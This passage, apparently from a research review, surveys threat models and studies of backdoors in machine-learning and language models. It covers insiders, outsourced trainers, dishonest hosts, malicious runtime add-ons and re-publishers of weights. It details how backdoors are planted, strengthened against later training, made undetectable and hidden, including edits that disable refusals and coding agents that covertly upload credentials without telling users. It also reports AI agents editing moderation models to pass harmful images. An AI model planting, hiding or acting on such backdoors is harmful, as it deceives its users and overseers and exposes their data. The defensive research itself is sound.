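Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried about executives. A chief executive can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence reviewers. The report cites Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents. None involved an AI model, although Volkswagen's cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. These cases show that senior people can hide misconduct, but not how likely an AI executive is to plant a backdoor.

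Junior engineers work directly with the data, the training code and the weights, and they attract less attention than an executive who suddenly asks for access. Requiring a second person's approval is useful against them because that person is usually independent, but it is much weaker against an executive who can tell the approver what to do. Once an executive controls the reviewers, the threat model should treat the attack as the owner's policy, even if the rest of the company doesn't know about it.

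### Whether the backdoor survives later training

An owner can plant a backdoor at the end of training, or test it after each stage and repair it. An insider may have access only to an early stage, in which case the backdoor has to survive whatever colleagues do to the model afterwards. An owner faces the same problem when customers fine-tune a released model.

Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, is the usual starting point. The researchers trained language models to contain backdoors, one of which made a model insert vulnerabilities into code when the trigger was present, and then gave the models safety training. The code backdoor remained active after reinforcement learning (training by reward) that favoured helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration it fired slightly more often afterwards, which might have been due to noise or a more capable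 model. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it, could hide a backdoor without removing it. Later researchers found that simple probes of a model's internal activity could detect sleeper agents of this kind, but it's unclear whether the probes would work on models whose deceptive behaviour had survived adversarial training.

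More recent work tests agents, which use tools as well as answer questions. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) backdoored three open coding models to send a file of credentials to the attacker. They assumed the attacker knew what kind of work the developer wanted the model for, but not the developer's data. They then trained the models further, as an honest developer would, first on examples of successful work and then by reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

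All three backdoors worked every time before the developer's training. The table gives the attack success rate after each stage for the ordinary backdoor and for a version the attacker strengthened before release to withstand further training.

| Model size (billion weights) | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
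|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning on honest examples removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely reduced what remained. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so a change of one or two points is not meaningful. The strengthened backdoor shows why an attacker who can prepare the model before release is more dangerous than one who only plants a backdoor and hopes it survives.

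However, the largest model is a poor example of a hidden backdoor. It solved 33.7 per cent of a standard set of software tasks before the attack, but the two backdoored versions solved only 6.7 and 5.3 per cent. Anyone who compared them with the original would have seen that something was wrong, so the backdoor met the second of the two requirements but not the first.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies a backdoor planted by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data. With one kind of trigger, the attack success rate on a model with 4 billion weights was 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent after all later training. With another, the rates were 13.1 and 10.5 per cent. These rates use Pass@32, which normally counts an input as a success if any of 32 attempts works, so they look higher than the measure used by Zhan and colleagues would show on the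 same model.

Attack success grew with model size in this study but peaked at the middle size in Zhan and colleagues' study. The largest model in Zhan and colleagues' study came from a newer family, so size was not the only difference, and the two studies planted their backdoors at different stages. Neither study supports a general rule that larger models keep backdoors better.

In the pre-training study, attack success stayed low until fine-tuning taught the model the format of a conversation. An insider with access only to pre-training could not have measured how well the backdoor would eventually work, and colleagues who tested the model at that stage would have seen little sign of it.

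## When the attacker is a service provider hired to train or host the model

A service provider has less freedom than an owner because a client sets the terms and can refuse the result, though how much less depends on the job. A company that trains a model to a client's specification controls the training run but then hands over the weights. A company that fine-tunes a model on the client's data may hand over the result, or keep it and sell access to it. A host may do no training, but it produces every reply that the client's users read.

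One company often both trains and hosts a model for the same client. A threat model should still treat training and hosting separately, because the client can inspect different things in each. A client who holds the weights can test them for months, while a client of a hosting service can inspect only the model's replies.

### Training to a client's specification

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set out an early threat model for outsourced training. The client needs a neural network but lacks the computers to train one. It sends the trainer a dataset and a description of the network, including the number of layers, the size of each layer and the function that the neurons apply. The trainer sends back the weights. The client doesn't fully trust the trainer, so it tests the model on validation data that the trainer has never seen, and accepts the model only if

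$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{\text{valid}}) \geq a^{*}$$

Here $F_{\Theta'}$ is the client's network with the returned weights $\Theta'$, $\mathcal{A}$ is its accuracy on the validation data $D_{\text{valid}}$, and $a^{*}$ is the lowest accuracy the client will accept. The client might base $a^{*}$ on the contract, its own knowledge of the task or a simpler model it trained itself.

A malicious trainer can use any method that produces weights good enough to pass the client's tests. It can add mislabelled examples to the data, change the learning rate or batch size, or set weights by hand. It can't change the architecture, because the client would notice. Otherwise, it could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. Instead, it has to find weights that make a single network of the agreed architecture both perform the client's task and respond to the trigger.

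Gu and colleagues first tried this on a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5 per cent accuracy. They trained it to misread one digit as another whenever the image had a small bright mark in the corner, and repeated this for all 90 pairs of digits. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.9 per cent of marked images produced the digit the attacker wanted. In some cases they had to change the learning rate and batch size to get the training to work, which a data donor couldn't have done.

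They then attacked a system, trained on 8,612 images of US roads, that finds traffic signs and classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They made three backdoored versions, each triggered by a different picture about the size of a sticky note on the sign. Each version was supposed to classify a stop sign with its trigger picture as a speed limit. The figures in the table are percentages.

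| Model | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | Not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that all three backdoored models would pass validation, because their average accuracy is close to the honest model's. That depends on the client's accuracy target. The model with the bomb trigger recognised clean speed-limit signs 12 percentage points less often than the honest model, so a client with a separate target for each type of sign would probably have rejected it. The model with the flower trigger beat the honest model on average and was less than 4 points worse on speed-limit signs. A careful trainer could make several versions, test them on held-out data, and deliver the one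 most likely to pass.

To test whether the trigger worked outside the dataset, the researchers put a sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This was only one photograph, but it showed a physical trigger, whereas the triggers in the training images were added by software.

Gu and colleagues also tested what happens when a user retrains the backdoored US model to recognise Swedish signs. The user keeps the early layers, which pick out shapes and colours, and trains the last three from scratch on clean Swedish images. The retrained model classified 74.9 per cent of clean signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7 per cent of a model retrained from a US model without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy was 61.6 per cent, compared with 70.2 per cent for the other model. The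 backdoor survived retraining, but its only effect was to make the model less accurate on signs with the trigger.

The researchers strengthened the attack by finding the neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplying the weights that fed them. With a factor of 20, accuracy on marked signs fell to 45.1 per cent, 25 points below the honest model, which the paper's abstract reports as a 25 per cent drop. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3 per cent with a factor of 20 and 59.4 per cent with a factor of 100. The attacker therefore had to choose between a stronger backdoor and a model that the user would want to keep. In 2026 Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors in coding agents also persisted better when the attacker had strengthened the backdoors before release.

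### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The client in *BadNets* runs one rather simple test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to show that a more thorough test would also miss some backdoors. In its example, a bank pays another company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret method for altering an application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. It can then sell this service to applicants.

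Their definition starts from an honest training algorithm called Train, which takes data and returns a classifier $h$ that labels each input either 1 or −1. A backdoor consists of two further algorithms. Backdoor takes the place of Train and returns a classifier $\tilde{h}$ together with a secret key $bk$. Activate uses the key to turn an input $x$ into a slightly different input $x'$, such that

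$$\lVert x - x' \rVert \leq \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

The number $\gamma$ limits how far the altered input may be from the original, and the minus sign means the classifier reverses its decision. In *BadNets* the trigger was the same picture on every traffic sign. Activate can make a different change to each input, so a defender may have no single pattern to look for.

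The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the classifiers that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces. Let $D$ be a program that examines a classifier and answers 1 if it suspects a backdoor. Then, for every efficient $D$,

$$\left| \Pr[D(h) = 1] - \Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] \right| \leq n^{-\omega(1)}$$

The attacker can increase the security parameter $n$, like the length of a password, to make detection harder. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of $n$. For a large enough $n$, $D$ flags honest and backdoored classifiers almost equally often, so its output is useless for detecting backdoors.

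Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two strengths of this guarantee. Under black-box undetectability, the program $D$ can only send inputs to the classifier and see its answers. Under white-box undetectability, $D$ has the complete description of the classifier, including every weight. NIST uses "black-box" and "white-box" to describe what an attacker knows, but here they describe the access of whoever is looking for the backdoor.

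They also call a backdoor non-replicable if someone who has seen many altered inputs, including ones made at their own request, is no better at producing a new one without the key than someone who has seen none. The bank's fraud investigators could collect many altered applications and still be unable to make another, and applicants who had paid for the service couldn't resell it.

### A signature check inside the classifier

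Goldwasser and colleagues' most general construction uses digital signatures. A signer has a secret key, with which it calculates a signature for any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is valid, but can't forge one. The malicious trainer builds the checking procedure into the classifier and treats part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If $w$ is the bulk of the input, $y$ is a single bit that encodes the answer the attacker wants, and $\sigma$ is the part that may hold a signature, the classifier works like this:

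$$\tilde{h}(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^{y} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An attacker with the secret key sets $y$ and fills in the right signature, changing at most $n+1$ bits of the input. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to see the backdoored behaviour. However many ordinary applications the bank tests, the classifier will give exactly the same outputs as the honest one.

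The construction works for every training procedure, and its backdoors are black-box undetectable and non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues assume only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Modern cryptography, including the encryption that protects a bank's connections, depends on the same assumption.

A client who examines the weights is better off, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the checking procedure and accept that someone who looks inside the model may find it. Even then, the client couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor, so it could show a court a suspicious component but no example of bad behaviour.

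The construction also adds neurons to the network. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature schemes need only four layers, so a deep network wouldn't have to become deeper. But a client who had fixed the size of every layer, as in *BadNets*, could still notice the extra neurons. The theorem is therefore most worrying for clients who don't check a model's structure.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

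Another construction in the same paper defeats a client who can read every weight and also has the training data. It covers a much narrower class of models, built by a method called random Fourier features. These models have one hidden layer, whose weights come from a random number generator and never change. Training sets only the final weights $w_i$, which combine the hidden units into a decision:

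$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left( \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\left( 2\pi \left( \langle g_i, x \rangle + b_i \right) \right) \right)$$

Each $g_i$ is a list of random weights drawn from a normal distribution, $\langle g_i, x \rangle$ is the sum of the inputs weighted by $g_i$, $b_i$ is a random shift, and $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of the total.

The malicious trainer runs this algorithm exactly as the client prescribed, on exactly the client's data. The only thing it changes is the source of the random numbers. It picks a secret key $bk$ and draws the weights $g_i$ from a distribution that looks normal, but in which $\langle g_i, bk \rangle$ is always very close to half an odd number, such as 1/2, 3/2 or 5/2. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds $bk$ to the input. This changes the angle inside every cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of $\pi$, which reverses the cosine's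 sign:

$$\cos\left( 2\pi \left( \langle g_i, x + bk \rangle + b_i \right) \right) \approx -\cos\left( 2\pi \left( \langle g_i, x \rangle + b_i \right) \right)$$

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the decision does too. This happens whatever the final weights are, so the trainer doesn't need to alter the client's training data. The proof assumes that the original sum isn't too close to zero, where small approximation errors could affect the result.

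To find this backdoor, an auditor would have to tell the doctored random numbers from genuine ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone who could do this efficiently could also use a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems, which involve finding short distances in grids with very many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and have based new encryption methods on them. The proof holds even if the trainer shows the client the random numbers it used.

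A client could therefore demand and receive a valid mathematical proof that the trainer had run the right algorithm on the right data, and still end up with a backdoored classifier. To prevent this, the client would also have to control or verify the random numbers used in training, for instance by supplying them itself. Few specifications for outsourced training are likely to mention random numbers.

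But this backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who has both the original and altered versions of an input can subtract one from the other to get the key, then apply it to any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They also sketch a similar attack on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs. Its proof assumes instead that no efficient program can find a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

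Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors exist that no efficient detector can find. This is weaker than their claim that, under those assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". The theorems don't show that a trainer can avoid detection by poisoning the data, as Gu and colleagues did. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably fail their white-box definition of undetectability, because other researchers have built methods that detect the statistical traces it leaves.

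The white-box proofs also don't cover language models. Training repeatedly adjusts a language model's random starting weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in those weights could survive. The signature theorem covers any training procedure, but only for models that return one of two labels or a number between −1 and 1. An attacker could probably add a similar signature check alongside a language model, although a signature might look out of place in ordinary text such as a customer's letter.

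For trained language models, the evidence that backdoors can escape detection comes from experiments, such as Khilar's with models whose triggers stayed hidden from one detection method. A different method might still have found them. In a threat model for a language model, the 2022 theorems are a reason to distrust clean test results, but they don't prove that an auditor with the weights would find nothing.

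### Fine-tuning a model that the client never receives

So far the client has always received the weights, but customers of the large AI companies often don't. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a client who uploads a dataset and chooses the hyperparameters. The provider fine-tunes its proprietary model on that data and uses the result to answer the client's requests. This arrangement is common. The paper cites a 2024 statement by OpenAI that customers had fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through its service.

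These providers often own the base model too, so they also control everything done to it before the client hired them. The client can still run an acceptance test like the one in *BadNets*, but the provider chooses which model is tested and could serve a clean model during the test and a backdoored one afterwards.

Jin and colleagues list things a dishonest provider might do during fine-tuning, including two that don't involve backdoors. The provider could save money by training for less time than the client paid for. In their example, the client pays for three passes through 100,000 examples and gets one pass through 50,000. The provider could also start from a smaller, cheaper model than the contract specifies, or switch to one halfway through. In either case, the model might pass rough checks and do badly only on unusual inputs.

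The provider could also plant a backdoor. Jin and colleagues imagine a malicious employee who adds poisoned examples to the dataset before training and removes them afterwards, so that anyone who later checked the stored dataset would find it clean. The provider's managers might not know about this, so "the provider" in a threat model can mean a company or one person inside it, just as "the owner" can.

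Jin and colleagues present all of these as possibilities and don't report any real cases. Cutting costs seems the more likely kind of dishonesty, because it saves money immediately and needs no plan for using the model later. It also complicates an investigation, because a client whose fine-tuned model fails on a rare type of request can't tell from the failure alone whether somebody planted the fault or the provider stopped training too early.

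### What a host can do without a backdoor

A host can swap the model for a cheaper one, return stored answers to save computing time, or edit the replies. Jin and colleagues suggest that a malicious host might edit replies to steer the client's decisions, spread misinformation or extract data.

Suppose the host of the insurance company's letter-writing model wants to help certain claimants. It could write an ordinary program that checks each request for their names and rewrites the reply before sending it. This would look like a backdoor to the insurer's users, but an expert who later examined the weights would find the model that the insurer had approved. The evidence would be in the host's software and logs, so a threat model should list this attack separately from a backdoor in the weights.

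For the host, a program of this kind has several advantages over a backdoor. It needs no training, it won't fire by accident on something that merely resembles the trigger, and the host can apply it to one customer for a single afternoon and then delete it. But it works only while the attacker controls the server. A backdoor in the weights stays in them when they are copied to another server, so a contractor who expects to lose access when the job ends has more reason to plant one.

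Jin and colleagues argue that a client needs to check both fine-tuning and hosting, because a provider can do the first honestly and still cheat on the second. They propose that providers record evidence of their calculations for clients to spot-check later. However, their scheme assumes that the provider's base model is trustworthy, while the provider keeps the weights private and publishes only a checksum. If the provider had put a backdoor into the base model before any client signed up, the fine-tuning and hosting could both pass the audit, because the provider would have carried out every later step correctly.

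### When the provider's software is compromised

A provider can keep to its contract and still deliver a backdoored model if someone has tampered with the software it uses. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack on the runtime, the software that carries out a model's calculations on the provider's hardware. Runtimes accept add-ons from outside developers because no single team can support every kind of chip. An attacker could publish a malicious add-on under a name that resembles a genuine one and wait for engineers to install it, hoping to speed up training.

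The attacker in Gao and colleagues' code-poisoning example never saw the training run, but Rahaman and colleagues' add-on can react to training as it happens. It can read the hyperparameters, the labels, parts of the network's structure and the gradients, which training uses to correct the weights. It can read the training data only in the small batches that pass through memory, so it never has the complete dataset.

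The add-on's access depends on the runtime. During training in ONNX Runtime, it can read and change the gradients before the program applies them. In TensorRT, which many companies use to run finished models, it receives only the inputs to a single operation. The add-on has no special privileges on the machine, and it avoids opening network connections because monitoring tools might detect them.

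The paper's two main attacks also need a partner outside the provider, who agrees on a secret with the add-on's author beforehand. In one attack, the partner is a data donor who contributes a few poisoned images, each with a faint hidden mark. When the add-on detects the mark, it makes the training run repeat the image many times and gives the image more influence over the weights.

Rahaman and colleagues first poisoned 0.5 per cent of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, without using the add-on. The method from *BadNets* had an attack success rate of 0.9 per cent, and WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a mark, reached 10.1 per cent. With the add-on, both rates rose above 97 per cent, even when the partner had supplied only one poisoned image. The results were similar on two other image collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

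These tests used image classifiers, so they don't show that a single poisoned document would do the same to a language model. But they undermine the common argument in threat models that an outsider who controls a tiny share of the data can't do much harm. The experiments behind that argument use training software that hasn't been tampered with. If the software may be compromised, the share of poisoned data is a poor measure of the risk.

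The other attack, which Rahaman and colleagues tested on language models, steals the client's hyperparameters. Good settings are valuable because finding them takes a lot of computing. The researchers estimate that a search for a model like the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 could take up to 20 days on graphics chips, while the add-on reads the final settings in less than a second. Because the add-on has to get the settings to the partner without using the network, it hides them in the model itself.

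If the owner publishes the weights, the add-on encodes the settings in tiny changes to many of them, and the partner reads the settings from the downloaded file. If the owner offers only an API, the add-on uses the last part of training to teach the model to answer a few ordinary-looking questions with particular words, each of which stands for a setting. This is a backdoor, with the question as its trigger and the word as its payload, although a user who stumbled on it would see nothing harmful. Both methods recovered the settings without error in all 19 combinations of model and dataset.

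Threat models often specify that the attacker doesn't know the client's hyperparameters. A malicious add-on has access to them during the run, early enough to adjust its attack, while its partner has to wait until the owner releases the model. A threat model that includes compromised software should therefore specify who knows the hyperparameters and when they learn them.

Five malware scanners found nothing wrong with the add-on. Rahaman and colleagues explain that the scanners' public rules don't cover this kind of attack, so better rules might catch some versions of it. A valid signature on the package wouldn't help, because it only confirms who published the software. The paper notes that attackers have already compromised XZ Utils, a compression tool, and LiteLLM, a tool for working with language models. These incidents make the delivery route plausible, but the paper doesn't cite them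 as cases in which anyone altered a model.

A compromised add-on can also change a clean model's outputs while a company is running it, even with no outside partner involved. The add-on's author then has some of a host's power over what users see, without the host knowing. The client may see the same symptoms as with a dishonest host, but an honest host has good reason to open its logs and help find the cause.

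## When the attacker re-publishes released weights

A re-publisher has the finished weights but not the owner's training data or recipe. Once a victim runs the altered copy on its own machines, the attacker can't see what the victim types or how the model replies.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026), a November study of 18 models, describes an attacker in this position. The attacker can read and write the whole weight file and has a small set of reference texts and a target output of its choice, but has no access to the victim's private data, prompts or running system. Tanveer's examples are a malicious maintainer, someone who has taken over a publishing account, and someone who intercepts the file between a mirror site and a user. The last two don't need to win anyone's trust, because the victim thinks the file comes from the real publisher.

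This position is usually called weight-only access, which describes what the attacker receives but little of what the attacker can do next. Anyone with a suitable graphics card can fine-tune the copy on substitute data, choose the hyperparameters and training objective, and try again as often as they like. A re-publisher therefore has nearly an owner's control over its own copy. A threat model in which this attacker can edit a few weights but cannot train the model understates the attacker's abilities.

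The possible routes still differ in what they need and in which files they change.

| Route | What the attacker needs besides the release | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Direct weight edit | Sample inputs and a machine that can run the model | Some weights, perhaps a few thousand among billions |
| Fine-tuning | A dataset and a machine that can train the model | Often most of the weights |
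| Adapter | The same as for fine-tuning | An extra file, while the base model stays the same |
| Edited tokenizer | Knowledge of the model's vocabulary | The file that turns words into tokens |
| Edited chat template | Knowledge of how the template works | The template |

### Editing the weights directly

Most early attackers planted backdoors by training on poisoned examples. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, instead changed the weights of trained image classifiers directly. They looked for neurons that the classifier could lose without becoming noticeably less accurate, made them respond strongly to the trigger, and connected them to the label they wanted the classifier to output.

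Editing the weights required only 50 to 250 sample images, while the poisoning attacks used for comparison altered 5 to 20 per cent of the training set. Across four image collections, the edited networks gave at least 96 per cent of triggered images the attacker's label, and their accuracy on clean images fell by about three percentage points at most. An edit took a few minutes on the simpler networks and an hour on the most complex one.

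These results are often relevant to a re-publisher, but Hong and colleagues formally assume outsourced training, in which the client hands over its data. They add that an attacker could start from a public model and use similar images from the internet. But they drew their own samples at random from the same distribution as the classifier's data, so a re-publisher with only roughly similar images might do worse.

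Language models are much larger, and it wasn't obvious that small edits would still work on them. Li, Liu and colleagues found that several older editing attacks were much less effective on modern open models. Tanveer's method, which also had mixed results, uses gradients to find the weights that would most raise the probability of the target output, and changes them slightly. It is close to fine-tuning on a single example, except that each step changes only a small part of the model.

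The most striking result concerns Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion weights. After 300 steps, which took 332 seconds, the edited model produced a short marker word when the trigger was present. About 0.0002 per cent of its weights had changed, or something like 5,600 numbers. To see whether the edit had disturbed the model's ordinary behaviour, Tanveer ran the original and the edited version on eight fixed prompts and compared their predictions for the next token at each position. The comparison used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

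$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $i$ and $q_i$ is the edited model's probability for the same token. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. For Phi-2 it averaged 0.000015, far below the study's cut-off of 0.01, and both models put the same token first at every position.

The test used only eight prompts and compared the two models only on the next token at each point in a text that Tanveer supplied. It doesn't show that they would write the same full answers, or that the edited one would do equally well on a real task. An attacker could run the same check and still release a copy that users find odd.

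Tanveer compared six edited models with their originals, and only Phi-2 met the cut-off. Phi-4-mini learned to produce the marker, which met the second requirement for a backdoor. But its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) rose from about 33 to almost 10,900, so the attack failed the first requirement because nobody would adopt that model.

In the main runs, 8 of the 18 models produced the exact marker. Two more did so after Tanveer allowed larger changes, and the backdoor worked in Gemma-2 with three of the four triggers tried. The remaining seven never produced the marker, though some of those runs were incomplete. Each insertion result comes from a single run, so a failure is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Tanveer points out that another group backdoored Gemma-4, one of the seven, with a different procedure.

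A marker word is harmless, and a real attacker would want something more useful. Tanveer compared the marker with a longer output, a request to use a tool, in ten models. Only GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B produced the whole request, and Phi-2 still had not done so after 10,000 steps. Tanveer has therefore shown that the tiny, almost invisible edit works only for the marker word. Tanveer also did not show that any software carried out the tool requests, which would depend on how the victim's system reads, authorises and runs them.

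### Editing a model so that it stops refusing

Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) chose a more harmful payload in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*. They wanted a chat model to answer dangerous requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Earlier edits taught the model to open its reply with agreement, but it would often drift back into a refusal or harmless advice. This may be one reason such attacks were less effective on newer models.

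The researchers worked on the model's internal activity instead. They measured how that activity differs, on average, between requests the model answers and requests it refuses. They then changed the weights so that the trigger pushes the activity towards answering. To hide the edit, they recorded the activity on ordinary inputs in a matrix $K_0$ and required the weight change $\Delta$ to satisfy

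$$\Delta K_0 = 0$$

The change must not affect any of the recorded activity. The set of changes that meet this condition is called the null space, which is where the title comes from.

The attacker needs some public examples and write access to the weights. The main experiments used 10,000 harmless prompts and 256 harmful ones, but the attack remained stable with as few as 16 samples. The table shows how often three models gave a harmful answer on StrongREJECT, a set of dangerous requests with a scoring rule that checks whether the reply would help. The last column shows how much of the original model's scores on three ordinary benchmarks the edited model kept. All figures are percentages.

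| Model | Original, no trigger | Edited, no trigger | Edited, with trigger | Ordinary scores kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.3 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 2.3 | 53.5 | 98.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.9 | 6.3 | 45.7 | 97.2 |

The backdoor stays hidden mainly because of the null-space condition. When Yin and colleagues removed this condition from the attack on Llama-3, the model gave harmful answers to 63.7 per cent of the requests even without the trigger and kept only 61.2 per cent of its ordinary scores. But the condition preserves the model's normal behaviour only on the kinds of input that the attacker recorded, and the researchers acknowledge that real users' prompts may differ from their reference set. They also treat very small values as zero, so the guarantee is approximate even for the recorded inputs.

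Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples had a higher success rate than the edit on Qwen (51.6 per cent) but a lower one on Llama-3 (44.7 per cent). It also cut Llama-3's score on a mathematics test from 74.6 to 48.8. A patient attacker could probably reduce that damage with a better dataset, but the edit avoided it without one.

A threat model that includes this attack should explain why the attacker wants a backdoor. Someone who only wants dangerous answers can remove the refusals from a private copy without publishing anything. A backdoor becomes useful when the victim hosts the model and the attacker, or an accomplice, wants that service to misbehave. The attacker may want to use the service's tools, get its data or embarrass the company.

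### Asking an AI agent to make the edit

All of these edits take some expertise. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave much of the work to two AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. The targets were five small vision-language models, which take an image and text as input. The agents could inspect and edit the weights and run the model, but they could not train it or look anything up online. They had 50 sample images, and a separate server scored their attempts on 50 others.

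Three of the models screen images for harmful content. The agents' backdoor made them rate a harmful image as safe when the attacker added a trigger, a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Five of the six runs on these models produced a working backdoor, and Anthropic's safety filters blocked the other. On three benchmarks, the trigger made the edited model pass between 93 and 100 per cent of the images it would otherwise have flagged. Results on clean images changed by no more than 0.02. The agents changed between 0.0003 and 0.023 per cent of the weights, and each run took one to two and a half hours and cost less than $30.

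A re-publisher doesn't know which rules a customer will give the model, but this attack didn't require that knowledge. The agents worked with eight moderation policies that the researchers had written, and the backdoors still succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time on a benchmark of policies the agents had never seen.

The other two models read text in images, and the backdoor made them give a fixed answer whatever the document contained. It worked on 96 to 100 per cent of triggered images in five of six tests. In the sixth, which used scanned receipts, it worked on only 78 per cent for one model, and most failures were on tall, narrow images. Even when the attack failed, the model gave a garbled version of the attacker's answer, so the reply was still wrong.

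Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that an attacker can do this by simply "asking an agent to do it", which slightly understates the work involved. They built an isolated workspace, three special tools and the scoring server, wrote a method for the agents to follow, and presented the job to them as harmless weight editing. Still, the attacker they describe needs much less knowledge of neural networks than Hong and colleagues' attacker.

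Many victims will round the re-published weights to save memory, so the attacker can't be sure the backdoor will survive. Tanveer's Phi-2 backdoor stopped producing its exact marker after a simulated rounding to 8 bits. When Dabholkar and colleagues applied a standard rounding tool to their models, one backdoor in an image-screening model kept working perfectly at both 8 and 4 bits, but several other edited models lost the backdoor and also began to give nonsense on clean images. An attacker can avoid this uncertainty by rounding the weights, testing the backdoor in the rounded copy and publishing that copy.

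### Fine-tuning the copy

An attacker can use a language model to write the dataset for fine-tuning. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software work by issuing commands to a computer. They made a clean and a poisoned version of each. In the poisoned version, the date was later and the assistant issued one extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. They then fine-tuned two open Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on both versions.

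The trigger is the system date. The model behaves normally until a chosen year, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's system and no accomplice to type a trigger phrase. Anyone who tests the model before that year without changing the date will see nothing wrong.

The poisoned models issued the extra command on at least 99.6 per cent of 1,000 triggered requests and on at most 0.6 per cent of requests without the trigger. In the main test, none of their replies to the user mentioned the command. The researchers never explicitly trained the models to leave it out of their replies. They added the command but kept the assistant's original replies, and the models learned to describe only the legitimate work. When the untouched base model was shown the same command in its conversation, it mentioned the upload in more than 90 per cent of its replies.

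The success rate counts the commands that the model wrote, not the uploads that reached the attacker. A victim could stop an upload if their software asks for approval or blocks unknown destinations. The extra command was also the same every time, and real requests would vary more than the test conversations, which came from the same generator as the training data.

Pallakonda and colleagues then trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of data. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90 per cent of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, however small the clean dataset was, and success became common from about 1,000. The amount of clean data affected how often installed backdoors fired on ordinary requests. Of the 36 installed with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 fired on no more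 than 2 per cent of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of the 27 installed with more poisoned examples than clean ones.

Near the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on the random seed. Four runs that differed only in their seed finished with almost the same training error, but their attack success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent. A re-publisher can run the training four times and upload the model with the highest success rate.

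### Publishing an adapter

The attacker can also publish an adapter. The user can then get the base model from its real owner and check its hash, so the only untrusted file is the adapter, which is small. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the attacker controls the adapter's training data, hyperparameters and objective, and can test the adapter as much as it likes before uploading it. The attacker cannot alter the base model, the user's software or the user's prompts.

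The adapter in this study turns a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model into a filter for prompt injection, meaning text that tries to make an AI system ignore its instructions. The backdoor makes the filter let such text through when the trigger phrase comes before it. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, all 60 malicious test inputs passed. The scoring rule counted a reply with neither label as a success for the attacker, but this can't explain much of the result, since an adapter trained without poison let through only 1.7 per cent.

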